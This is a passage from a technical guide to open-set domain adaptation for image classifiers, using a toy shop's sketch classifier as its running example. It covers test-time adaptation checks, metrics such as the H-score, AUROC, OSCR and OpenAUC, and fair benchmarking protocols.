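UAPA keeps an average feature direction, or prototype, for each class and updates it after every ten batches that contain accepted samples. Besides lowering or raising entropy, it pulls accepted samples towards their prototypes and pushes flagged ones away from the nearest prototype. Its AUROC, averaged over CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, was 0.947, compared with 0.902 without the prototype updates.

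The method had the best OSCR, which combines recognition and rejection, at every tested unseen share from 10% to 90%. Its lead was smallest at 90%, where its score also fell. Unseen classes that were more similar to the known ones remained difficult to detect. When Hu and colleagues split CIFAR's classes into known and unseen ones, UAPA's AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.621 for only recomputing the normalisation statistics.

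Batches with images from only one class were even harder. In that test on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a threshold that accepted 95% of known samples also accepted 94.5% of unseen ones. A customer who uploads 50 elephant photos in a row could create such a batch, so the engineer should mix uploads from several customers before adapting.

Hu and colleagues also reran ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C and obtained an AUROC of 0.851, well below the 0.938 that Zhao and colleagues reported. UniEnt's score barely changed, at 0.922 versus 0.923. Hu and colleagues used batches of 100 images instead of 200, but that may not be the only reason for ROSETTA's lower result. All their experiments used a single random seed.

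### Checks before and after adaptation

The engineer should first save the original model and its scores for a fixed set of sketches. The engineer can then check whether adaptation is likely to help by trying it on altered photographs, with horses again as the unseen class. This check compares accuracy on cats and dogs, and the AUROC for detecting horses, before and after adaptation.

The rehearsal should include batches with no horses, a few horses and only horses, in the order they might arrive. It also needs enough images to estimate AUROC precisely. If the true AUROC is about 0.78, the standard error is roughly 0.07 with 20 known and 20 unseen images, and 0.02 with 200 of each. With only 20 of each, you could easily miss a drop as large as Tent's on CIFAR-10-C.

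Most of these methods lower average entropy by design, so a drop on the real sketches is not evidence of success. The engineer can instead compare the saved scores with the new ones, separately for sketches that the original model accepted and those it flagged. If confidence rises equally in both groups, adaptation may be absorbing the elephants into the known classes. If feature vectors grow longer without turning towards their class, the added confidence is probably weak evidence of success.

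Two further warning signs are a sudden change in the share of flagged sketches and a shift of most predictions to one class. Neither proves that the model has failed, because customers may have started drawing more elephants or more cats. Labelling a few sketches that changed from flagged to accepted, and a few that changed the other way, would help the engineer find the cause. If most of the newly accepted sketches show elephants, the engineer should go back to the saved model and adapt it again with a stricter filter.

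## Measure recognition and rejection together

A stricter filter usually catches more elephants but also rejects more cats. To decide whether that is an improvement, the engineer needs a measure that covers both recognition and rejection. Common measures of this kind can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose the engineer has labelled a test set of 1,000 sketches, with 300 cats, 300 dogs, 300 horses and 100 elephants. Three methods handle them as follows, with equal accuracy on each known class:

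| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, given the right class | 810 | 720 | 540 |
| Known, given a wrong class | 90 | 72 | 36 |
| Known, rejected | 0 | 108 | 324 |
| Elephants rejected | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| Elephants accepted | 100 | 40 | 5 |

### Three metrics, three winners

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all samples that are either known and labeled correctly or unseen and rejected. It is 81% for A, 78% for B and 63.5% for C. Method A scores highest even though it rejects no elephants, because elephants are only a tenth of the test set. Silva and colleagues warn that this metric depends strongly on the balance of the classes. With 100 known sketches and 900 elephants, the same three methods would score 9%, 62% and 91.5%.

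Class averages remove this dependence on the number of samples. *OS\** is the mean accuracy over the $k$ known classes, where a rejected known sample counts as an error. *UNK* is the share of unseen-class samples that the method rejects. *OS* treats "unknown" as one more class and averages over all of them:

$$\text{OS} = \frac{k\,\text{OS}^* + \text{UNK}}{k+1}.$$

The H-score used in earlier sections is the harmonic mean of OS* and UNK:

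$$H = \frac{2\,\text{OS}^*\,\text{UNK}}{\text{OS}^*+\text{UNK}}.$$

| Metric (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 81.0 | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| OS* | 90.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| UNK | 0.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| OS | 67.5 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| H-score | 0.0 | 68.6 | 73.5 |

A has the highest overall accuracy, B the highest OS and C the highest H-score. B's lead in OS depends on the number of known classes. With 25 known classes instead of three and the same two rates, A would have the highest OS at 86.5%, compared with 79.2% for B and 61.3% for C.

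Because of that weakness of OS, Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020) proposed the harmonic mean, which they call HOS, in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*. A classifier that labels ten known classes perfectly and never rejects anything has an OS of 90.9%, and the figure rises with more known classes. When they ran UAN on Office-Home, it recognised 75.2% of the known samples and rejected almost none of the unseen ones, so its OS was 72.5% and its H-score was 0.1.

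Their results on Office show how much the choice of measure matters when comparing methods that do reject unseen classes. ROS, their own method, separates known from unseen samples by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The OS column below can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Method | OS* | UNK | OS | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 94.6 | 50.5 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| UAN | 93.4 | 40.3 | 88.6 | 55.1 |
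| Extra output (Saito and colleagues) | 87.2 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| ROS | 86.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 85.9 |

ROS ranks first on the metric introduced with it and last on OS, which that metric was meant to replace. The argument against OS is still sound, since a method that accepts half of the samples from unseen classes is hard to call the best open-set method. But the ranking reverses only because the two metrics weight rejection differently, and the data don't determine what that weight should be.

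### The trade-off inside the H-score

Compared with A, Method C catches 95 more elephants but loses 270 correct labels, a third of A's total. If catching an elephant is worth $r$ correct labels to the shop, methods A, B and C are worth $810$, $720+60r$ and $540+95r$. A is best when $r$ is below 1.5, B is best between 1.5 and 5.1, and C is best above 5.1. The H-score does not take $r$ into account and ranks C first.

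Its implied exchange rate also changes from one method to the next. Setting the change in $H$ to zero shows that a gain of one point in UNK makes up for a loss of

$$\left(\frac{\text{OS}^*}{\text{UNK}}\right)^2$$

points in OS*. At B's rates this is 1.78 points, so one more elephant is worth about 16 correctly labelled sketches. At C's rates it is 0.40 points, or about four sketches. The metric therefore pushes methods towards equal rates, whatever the two kinds of error cost.

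The trade-off becomes more extreme when elephants are rare, because the H-score doesn't depend on how many there are. With 10 elephants among 1,000 sketches, detecting one more would raise B's UNK from 60% to 70%. The H-score would then stay the same even if OS* fell from 80% to 67%, a loss of about 127 correct answers on the other 990 sketches.

The harmonic mean also doesn't distinguish known samples that were rejected from those given the wrong label. Of the 180 known samples that B gets wrong, it rejects 108, which a reviewer may correct, and mislabels 72, which nobody will check. A team that reviews its rejected samples should report the two numbers separately.

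Papers compute the H-score differently. Bucci and colleagues average the per-class accuracies over the known classes, while Chang and colleagues use the share of all known-class samples that are classified correctly. If a method recognises 90% of 600 cats, 60% of 200 dogs and 30% of 100 horses, the class average is 60% and the share of samples is 77%. With a UNK of 60%, the H-score is 60% using the class average and 67% using the share of samples.

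An overall H-score for several pairs of domains can be either the harmonic mean of the average rates or the average of the H-scores for each pair, and the two can differ. In the comparison by Bucci and colleagues, a method called AoD had mean recognition and rejection rates of 91.6% and 63.6% on Office, whose harmonic mean is 75.1. The mean of its six H-scores was only 71.9, because it rejected just 13.6% of the unseen samples on the DSLR-to-Amazon pair. The mean of the separate H-scores is more informative because it falls further when a method fails on one pair, but a table with every pair is better still.

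Some papers report an F1-score over the known classes instead. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that this metric can stay the same while rejection fails completely. For example, suppose two methods are tested on 100 sketches from known classes and 10 elephants from an unseen class. The first labels 90 of the known sketches correctly, gives the other ten a wrong known class and rejects every elephant. The second also labels 90 correctly, but rejects the other ten and accepts every elephant. Both have ten false positives and ten false negatives across the known classes, so both have an F1 of 0.90. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) adds that a common version of the metric uses a different threshold for each class, so one sample can count as both known and unknown, and that these thresholds are often tuned on the test set.

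### When the unseen classes need sorting too

All these metrics treat the unseen classes as one group. If customers draw elephants and giraffes, the shop may want the rejected sketches to form two piles. Chang and colleagues proposed the *H³-score* for this purpose:

$$H^3 = \frac{3}{1/a_K + 1/a_U + 1/\text{NMI}}.$$

Here $a_K$ is the accuracy on known samples and $a_U$ is the rejection rate. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well clusters of the unseen-class samples match their true classes. It is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the classes and 1 if they match exactly. If NMI were 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, their H³-scores would be 72.0 and 63.6, so B would rank above C, whereas C ranks above B under the H-score.

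The third term also changes real comparisons. On Office, the universal adaptation method DCC led DANCE by 13.5 points in H-score but by only 1.5 in H³-score. However, the clustering step uses the true number of unseen classes, which the shop would not know. NMI therefore measures whether the features could be used to sort the new animals well, but not whether the method would detect that there are two of them.

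### Metrics that cover every threshold

A, B and C could be the same model. A classifier that gives 90% of the known sketches the right class would produce A's results if it accepted everything, B's with a moderate threshold and C's with a strict one. Its H-score would range from 0 to 73.5 for the same set of predictions, so a low value may reflect the threshold more than the model.

Threshold-free metrics follow the model through all its thresholds. For a threshold $\theta$ on a score where higher means more familiar, they use three rates:

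- the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of known samples that score at least $\theta$, whatever class they get
- the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of unseen-class samples that score at least $\theta$
- the *correct classification rate* (CCR), the share of known samples that score at least $\theta$ and also get the right class

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (C) | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
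| Moderate (B) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| None (A) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Plotting TPR against FPR gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Joining these points and the origin with straight lines gives an area of 0.846, so a randomly chosen sketch from a known class has an 84.6% chance of scoring as more familiar than a randomly chosen elephant sketch.

*FPR at 95% TPR* is the share of unseen samples accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. Here it is 75%, which makes the same curve look much worse. Unlike AUROC, this metric depends on which group a paper calls positive. If elephants are the positives, it becomes the share of known sketches rejected when the detector catches 95% of the elephants, which is 36%.

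Plotting CCR against FPR gives the *OSCR* curve. It differs from the ROC curve only in that an accepted sample from a known class must also have the right label to count. The curve reaches its maximum at an FPR of 1, where it equals the ordinary accuracy on the known classes, here 0.90.

*OpenAUC* is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that, for a random known sample and a random unseen one, the classifier labels the known sample correctly and also scores it as more familiar. With $h$ as the classifier and $s$ as the familiarity score,

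$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(h(x_K)=y_K \ \text{and}\ s(x_K)>s(x_U)\big).$$

In the example it is 0.770. The classifier and the score can come from different parts of the model, as they do in OVANet.

The open-set tests in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* show how misleading a fixed threshold can be. They use PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and hold out one style at a time as the target. The SWAD method had the lowest H-score of the 12 methods, at 71.6, but its OSCR of 82.2 was the fourth best of the 11 for which the paper could compute one. Apparently, its familiarity scores separated the classes well but the preset threshold was in the wrong place. An engineer who looked only at the H-score would have discarded a good model instead of adjusting its threshold.

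### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on which class the classifier assigns to an accepted sample. If the example classifier called every cat a dog and every dog a cat, its accuracy on known sketches would drop from 90% to about a third, but its AUROC would stay at 0.846.

In a less artificial case, *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called SpHOR on birds and on cars, with confidence as the score. Its AUROC was 80.8% against the easier set of unseen birds and 81.4% against the harder set of unseen cars. Its OSCR was lower for birds (67.4%) than for cars (78.7%) because the model recognised 77.1% of the known birds and 92.9% of the known cars.

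Reporting accuracy next to AUROC fixes part of the problem, but *OpenAUC* proves that adding or multiplying the two does not. For example, suppose a classifier is given two sketched cats and an elephant that it should reject. It labels the first cat correctly and calls the second a dog. If only the first cat scores above the elephant, accuracy and AUROC are both 0.5, and a threshold just above the elephant's score rejects the elephant and keeps the correctly labeled cat. If only the second cat scores above the elephant, both are still 0.5, but any threshold that rejects the elephant also rejects the correctly labeled cat. The OpenAUC metric is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

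The strongest criticism of AUROC is in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), where Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using it for open-set classification and include it only to show that it can lead to wrong conclusions. In their easiest test, the known classes are 116 dog breeds and the unseen classes are 166 kinds of non-animal object. Both methods below start from a network trained to spread its predictions evenly across the known classes when shown other four-legged animals. One method scores each image by its largest logit. The other, OpenMax, lowers the class probabilities of images that lie far from the class means.

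| | Largest logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| CCR at FPR 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| CCR at FPR 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| CCR at FPR 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The largest logit has a higher AUROC than OpenMax, but OpenMax keeps far more correct answers when few unseen images may be accepted. The test set has 8,300 unseen images, so an FPR of 0.001 allows only eight of them, which makes the comparison at that rate noisy. OpenMax also keeps more correct answers at an FPR of 0.01, which allows 83.

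This reversal is more likely to come from AUROC averaging over all false positive rates than from it ignoring class labels. Most of those rates are far higher than any application would accept. Wrong labels can hardly explain the reversal, because the two methods are almost equally accurate without rejection. OpenAUC averages over the same range and can mislead in the same way.

Bisgin and colleagues also object to the area under the OSCR curve. Some classifiers give many unseen samples a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, so no threshold reaches a low FPR and the curve stops partway. The pairwise formula for OpenAUC still gives a number if ties count as failures, but a reader can't tell from it that low FPRs are unattainable. For tuning, they instead add up the CCR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, counting it as zero wherever the curve doesn't extend that far.

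AUROC is still useful because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of unseen samples, and *OpenAUC* describes this independence as an advantage. It is the right metric when only the ranking matters, for example when someone will review the sketches starting with the least familiar. It also works for comparing two scores, such as entropy and energy, on the same frozen classifier, since the classifier assigns the same labels in both cases. Bucci and colleagues use AUROC to evaluate the first stage of ROS, which only has to split the target before adaptation. Their rotation score had an AUROC of 0.915 on Office, against 0.799 for the binary classifiers in STA.

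Bahavan and colleagues report AUROC for rejection, accuracy for recognition, and OSCR as the main joint metric. This seems a sensible compromise, since strength in one task can mask weakness in the other. Measuring both matters even more for adapted models, because adaptation can raise accuracy while lowering AUROC, as Tent did on CIFAR-10-C.

### Precision when elephants are rare

None of the rates so far tells the shop what it will find in the reject pile. *Precision* does, as the share of flagged samples that really belong to an unseen class. With an unseen share $\alpha$, a detection rate $d$ and a false rejection rate $f$ on known samples,

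$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d + (1-\alpha) f}.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 sketches show elephants, the only unknown class, and a detector flags 90% of the elephants and 10% of the known sketches as unknown. It flags 9 elephants and 99 cats, dogs and horses, so only 9 of its 108 flags are right. If the classifier labels every accepted known sketch correctly, OS* and UNK are both 90%, and the H-score is also 90%.

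| Unseen share | Elephants flagged per 1,000 sketches | Known sketches flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 62% | 558 | 38 | 94% |

If all classes are about equally large, the last row is close to the usual open-set version of Office-Home, where 40 of the 65 classes are unseen. A detector can look nearly perfect on such a benchmark, yet most of what it rejects in the shop can be cats. For half of its flags to be correct when 1% of samples come from unseen classes, it would have to cut its false rejection rate from 10% to 0.9%.

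A precision of 8% may still be useful. Someone who checks the 108 flagged sketches will find nine elephants, whereas they would expect to find one in 108 random sketches. But if the shop automatically deleted every flagged sketch, it would lose 11 good ones for each elephant it removed. The AUPRC figures for CoLOR and the methods it is compared with also depend on the share of samples from unseen classes, so the engineer should recalculate precision for the share they expect.

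Rare classes also make the detection rate uncertain. If a method detects nine of ten elephants, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 60% to 98%. With so few elephants, a difference of five or ten points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, even if the test set contains thousands of samples from known classes.

### Which numbers to report

No single metric suits all the decisions an engineer might face, and the table below suggests a small set for each.

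| Purpose | Report |
|---|---|
| Label sketches automatically at a set threshold | OS*, UNK, the share of known samples rejected, and the total cost under a stated cost for each error |
| Compare models before choosing a threshold | the OSCR curve, CCR at one or two tolerable FPRs, and accuracy without rejection |
| Compare scores on one frozen classifier | AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, with the positive group named |
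| Send flagged sketches to a person | precision, detection rate and number of flags at the expected unseen share |
| Sort the unseen classes into groups | UNK and NMI, with a note on who supplied the number of groups |
| Compare with published results | the H-score for each pair of domains, always with OS* and UNK |

The H-score belongs in the last row because so many papers use it, and OpenAUC can accompany the OSCR curve when a table needs one number per model. A report of any metric that depends on a threshold also has to state how the engineer set the threshold and on which data. The five counts in the first table of this section are worth publishing too, since they take up little space. With the number of samples and correct answers in each class, they let a reader who weighs the errors differently or has a different share of elephants work out which method would suit them.

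## Compare methods under a fair protocol

Besides the method, a published score depends on which classes the researchers hid, which network they started from and how they chose the settings. Papers differ in all three, so the engineer cannot simply pick the method with the highest H-score.

### How the benchmarks divide their classes

Researchers build most open-set benchmarks by hiding labels in datasets made for closed-set adaptation. Office-31, also called Office, has 4,652 images. Office-Home has 15,500, and VisDA has about 150,000 rendered images and 50,000 real ones. DomainNet has 345 classes in six domains. For time series, Mussard and colleagues built UniDABench from HAR, HHAR and Sleep-EDF, which have five or six classes each. They removed one class from each domain.

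| Dataset and setting | Shared classes | Source-only | Unseen | Unseen share of target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, open-set | 10 | 0 | 11 | 52% |
| Office-Home, open-set | 25 | 0 | 40 | 62% |
| Office-Home, universal | 10 | 5 | 50 | 83% |
| VisDA, open-set | 6 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| DomainNet, universal | 150 | 50 | 145 | 49% |
| HAR and HHAR | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Sleep-EDF | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

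The last column counts classes, and the share of samples can be quite different because the classes are not equally large. Still, unseen classes are not as rare in any of these targets as in a shop where one sketch in a hundred shows an elephant. CoLOR had its clearest lead when they were about that rare.

For the open-set image splits, Alvarenga e Silva and colleagues follow the custom of sorting the class names alphabetically and taking the first ones as known. In the toy shop, this would make cat, dog and elephant known and horse unseen. A fixed order lets researchers compare results across papers on the same split, but it does not control how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones.

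### Testing on the adaptation data

In the usual protocol, called *transductive* testing, researchers adapt a method to all the unlabelled target images and then test it on those same images. The protocol is legitimate because the method never gets the test labels. It suits a shop that only wants to sort 500 sketches it already has.

Testing on the sketches used for adaptation is less informative if new sketches arrive every day. A network that has trained on an elephant sketch with the pseudo-label "unknown" may reject that sketch but accept a new sketch of an elephant. To check for this, the engineer could adapt on 400 sketches and test on the other 100. All the sketches from one customer should go on the same side of the split, since they may be near-copies.

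In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) criticise earlier work for testing on data already used to adapt the model or choose its settings. They split the target data into training, validation and test parts, and UniDABench also holds out a test part. However, this leaves fewer samples for adaptation.

A held-out split also helps when unseen classes are rare. With 1,000 sketches and an unseen share of 1%, only ten elephants are available to measure the detection rate. The engineer could adapt on those 1,000 sketches, test on 300 other elephants, and calculate the precision for an unseen share of 1%. This works only if the adapted model scores each sample independently. Received mass depends on the other samples in the test set, so for a transport score the test set also needs a realistic unseen share.

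### Tuning on target labels

Adaptation methods have settings such as loss weights, learning rates and the number of training steps. Many researchers have chosen these settings using the target labels they need for the final test, which an engineer without labels cannot do. Three large studies measured how much using target labels this way affects results, mainly on closed-set tasks.

Ericsson and colleagues trained six adaptation methods on 21 pairs of domains, with ten random settings for each method. They saved 20 checkpoints per run and then selected a model in different ways, including 15 criteria that need no target labels. These are the average accuracies on the target test data for some of them:

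| How the model was selected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 69.9 |
| V-measure | 66.3 |
| Accuracy on source data | 65.6 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 62.1 |
| Soft Neighborhood Density | 34.5 |
| No adaptation | 63.5 |

V-measure scores the agreement between two groupings of the samples, here clusters and predicted labels. It had the best average rank, but adaptation with it gained only 2.8 points, compared with 6.4 when target labels guided the choice. With the wrong criterion, adaptation did much worse than no adaptation.

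A bad choice of model can reduce accuracy even more when the source data are no longer available. On Office-Home, one clustering criterion selected versions of the NRC method with an average accuracy of 6.7%, although the candidates included the unadapted model, which had an accuracy of 56.5%.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) used nested cross-validation on images, text, tables and brain recordings, with an inner split for choosing settings and an outer split for the final test. The correlation between each label-free criterion and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for source accuracy weighted towards target-like samples, and at most 0.06 for Soft Neighborhood Density and prediction entropy. Circular validation still leaves a lot of uncertainty, as models that scored near 1 had accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%.

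Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when label-free criteria replaced target labels. Lalou and colleagues name three, two of which use optimal transport, and suggest that these methods may lose accuracy because they have more settings or are more sensitive to them. Even their results with label-free criteria are slightly optimistic because, for each method, they report the criterion with the highest average target accuracy, which they could identify only with labels.

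In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) changed the class proportions in the target and tested 560 pairs of source and target distributions. They tuned on held-out source data. Changing only the rule for stopping training changed accuracy by about 2% on images and 8% on tabular data. When class proportions changed severely, most adaptation methods were less accurate than the unadapted classifier, although many had helped when the proportions stayed the same.

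Tuning can account for much of a small gain in open-set papers too. Alvarenga e Silva and colleagues tried four weights for their additional loss on Office-31 and kept the one with marginally better results overall. When the negatives were real target samples, the H-score was 0.8 points above OVANet's with the best weight and 0.2 points above with the worst. When the negatives were altered copies of those samples, one weight gave an H-score 0.6 points below OVANet's.

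### Do label-free criteria survive unseen classes?

Source accuracy and circular validation both score a model on its labels for the source photographs, which include no elephants. Circular validation adapts from the source to the target, labels the target, adapts back and checks whether the source samples get their original labels. If the adapted model labels every elephant in the target a horse, the source photographs of horses can still be labelled correctly. Both criteria could therefore give a perfect score to a model that misses every elephant. Kechaou and colleagues' reverse validation allows for unseen classes, but it detects only excessive rejection.

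Criteria that reward confidence are worse, because they can favour the wrong model. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, propose the *Transfer Score*. It combines how evenly the classifier divides the feature space, how clearly the target features form clusters, and the mutual information between inputs and predictions. With $\bar p$ as the average prediction, the last part is

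$$\frac{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}}{\log k}.$$

This part of the score is high when individual predictions are confident and the predicted classes are balanced overall. Suppose 20% of the sketches show elephants and the rest show cats, dogs and horses in equal numbers, which a model labels with full confidence. If the model gives each elephant equal probabilities for the three classes, this part of the score is 0.80. If it confidently labels every elephant a horse, the value rises to 0.97. The other two parts do not correct this, since elephants can form a clear cluster among the horses.

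*Soft Neighborhood Density* (SND) avoids one weakness of entropy. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, developed it after finding that a badly adapted model can break up groups of similar target samples and still make confident predictions. SND scores how tightly the samples group together. It takes the vector of predicted probabilities for each target sample, scales it to length 1, and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every two samples as a dot product. It then turns each sample's similarities to the others into probabilities:

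$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/0.05)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(S_{il}/0.05)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The small divisor of 0.05 gives distant samples almost no weight. If a sample has $m$ identical neighbours and all other samples are far away, its entropy is about $\log m$. SND is therefore high when samples have many close neighbours, and the engineer would choose the model with the highest SND.

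Take twelve sketches, three each of cats, dogs, horses and elephants, and assume the predictions for the known classes are fully confident:

| Model | SND |
|---|---|
| Correct on known classes, even predictions for elephants | 0.70 |
| Correct on known classes, every elephant labelled a horse | 1.15 |
| Every sketch labelled a cat | 2.40 |

SND ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. Merging the elephants with the horses gives each of those six sketches five close neighbours instead of two. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that SND becomes very large if a model gives every target sample the same output. They recommend checking the training loss on the source, which would catch the third model but not the second.

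SND worked well in its original tests, which covered closed-set and partial adaptation. On closed-set tasks, the models selected by SND averaged 74.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the best available models and 66.4% for the worst. In one partial-adaptation task, selecting by entropy gave a model with 35.1% accuracy, while selecting by SND gave one with 70.8%. The poor results in the later studies probably have to do with the candidate models. Ericsson and colleagues' random settings produced some nearly useless models, and collapsed models can get the highest SND scores.

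Saito and colleagues left open-set tuning to future work. In UniDABench, Mussard and colleagues rejected label-free criteria because they cannot assess a model when new classes appear. They tuned on labelled validation pairs instead, and did the same in their later source-free benchmark. A shop could do this with labelled sketches from another shop, though the best settings for those sketches may not be the best for its own.

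There is no good evidence for any of the criteria above when the target has unseen classes. The rehearsal on altered photographs, with horses as the unseen class, is the more defensible choice for an engineer who has only labelled photographs.

### What else changes the ranking

The choice of unseen class can change which method wins. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated their tests with randomly drawn unseen classes and data splits. On CIFAR-100, CoLOR had the highest mean AUROC, 0.77, but it was the best of eight methods in only 10 of 25 runs. ARPL, a detector that does not use target data, had a mean of 0.76 and won eight runs. A paper that tested only one division of CIFAR-100 could easily have reported a different winner. On SUN397, CoLOR won 14 of 15 runs.

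The choice of domains also affects the comparison. UniJDOT had the highest mean H-score across UniDABench's ten HAR pairs but ranked first on only five of them. PPOT ranked first on four and DANCE on one, while UAN, which had the second-highest mean, ranked first on none.

Rankings also depend on which classes the domains share. He et al. tested methods with the same CLIP model in four settings. On Office-Home, UniOT beat OVANet by 4.1 points in the open-set setting. When the target lacked some source classes and had no new ones, UniOT's accuracy was 74.8%, behind OVANet at 81.9% and the unadapted model at 81.8%. A test of openness should therefore include targets without unseen classes. Alvarenga e Silva et al. varied the number of unseen classes on Office-31 from 3 to 11 and found roughly stable results, but they did this for only one version of their own method.

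The *backbone*, the network that computes the features, can matter more than the adaptation method. These are H-scores in the universal setting, as He and colleagues report them:

| Method | Office-31, ResNet-50 | Office-31, CLIP | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.9 | 75.8 | 60.9 | 76.2 |
| DANCE | 80.3 | 89.7 | 49.2 | 83.9 |
| OVANet | 86.5 | 92.1 | 71.8 | 85.0 |
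| UniOT | 91.1 | 91.1 | 76.6 | 86.3 |

On Office-Home, DANCE scores 12 points below the unadapted model with ResNet-50 but 8 points above it with CLIP. On Office-31, OVANet overtakes UniOT when CLIP replaces ResNet-50. The unadapted CLIP model nearly matches the best adapted ResNet on Office-Home, so a new method that uses CLIP can beat older ResNet results without adapting better. Some of the ResNet results come from earlier papers, so the backbone may not be the only difference.

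Copied results can themselves make a comparison unreliable. For DANCE on Office-Home in the open-set setting, He and colleagues list an H-score of 12.9, while Alvarenga e Silva and colleagues list 63.1. Both tables include results from previous papers. A new method would look excellent or ordinary depending on which number it was compared with.

On the HAR time-series data, UniOT ranked second of six methods with the TSLANet network and fifth with a frequency-based network. In the 2026 source-free benchmark, Mussard and colleagues found that large pretrained networks did not consistently beat ordinary ones.

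Results also depend on how samples are batched. Methods that split every batch into known and unseen classes wrongly reject samples when a batch contains only known classes. Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this error because they have so many samples from unseen classes that nearly every random batch contains some. The order of the samples matters too, as Hu and colleagues showed when they got poor results with single-class batches.

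Repeated runs of the same method give different results. Alvarenga e Silva and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations of up to 1 point. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead on a single pair of domains is weak evidence. More seeds would reduce this uncertainty but would not show how the methods perform on other unseen classes.

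### Classes that pretraining may have covered

CLIP's training data are not public and may well include elephants, even if the shop's photographs do not. Chaudhari and colleagues object that researchers therefore cannot choose classes that are truly new to such models or compare methods fairly. A high score might mean that the method detects new classes, or only that CLIP learned to recognize elephants during training.

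This concern also applies to older backbones, because most of the image methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose labelled classes include many everyday objects. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore chose SUN397, whose scene categories differ from ImageNet's, and trained their CIFAR-100 network from scratch.

One could reply that real systems use pretrained models, so excluding CLIP would make tests less realistic. An engineer who can use CLIP has no reason to give up what it has learned about classes such as elephants. He et al. use this knowledge to search for nouns that describe the target images.

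This reply is convincing for elephants but not for every unseen class. A toy creature that the shop invented last month has no common name and probably no pictures in the pretraining data. A test with elephants measures how well the system handles familiar objects that are missing from the source labels, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the system handles the invented creature. The engineer should test familiar and newly invented objects separately.

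Researchers can roughly check whether CLIP's pretraining data covered the unseen classes by giving it the class names and measuring how well it classifies their images. High accuracy suggests that the data covered them, but low accuracy does not prove the opposite. A cleaner benchmark would use a model with public pretraining data, so that researchers could search the data for each class. Chaudhari and colleagues mention this option but expect it to take significant effort.

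### A protocol to follow

The following protocol is for comparing methods on a dataset with labels in both domains. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Split the target into 60% for adaptation, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test, and keep images from the same person or object together. Use the validation part without labels. Report results on the adaptation part as well if the application is to sort a fixed collection.

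2. Draw five random divisions into known and unseen classes, and publish the lists. In each division, choose near unseen classes, such as donkeys when horses are known, and distant ones, such as teapots. Decide which are near from a class hierarchy before running any method.

3. Use unseen shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Keep the known samples the same and change only the number of unseen ones. With 1,000 known samples, this means adding 0, 10, 53, 250 or 1,000. Repeat one of these conditions with different proportions of the known classes.

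4. Give every method the same backbone, and rerun the older methods instead of copying their scores. Include an unadapted classifier with confidence and with the largest logit as its score. Also include a domain discriminator, and a simple alignment of means and covariances. Linear alignment of this kind had some of the best average ranks in *SKADA-Bench*.

5. Tune each method on a rehearsal with a hidden source class and altered source images, or on a separate pair of labelled domains. The classes hidden for tuning should not be among the unseen classes in the final test. Allow the same number of trials for every method, for example 20, and keep the unadapted model among the candidates. Then fix the settings and the threshold rule for all the test conditions. Results tuned on target labels can appear in a separate column as an upper limit.

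6. Run each condition with at least three random seeds. Use randomly mixed batches first, then test batches with only known samples, only unseen samples and a single class.

7. Report recognition and rejection separately for every pair of domains and every unseen share. At a share of 0%, the H-score is undefined, so report the accuracy and the share of known samples rejected. Give the variation between class divisions separately from the variation between seeds, and state the pretraining data, the batch size and the number of tuning trials.

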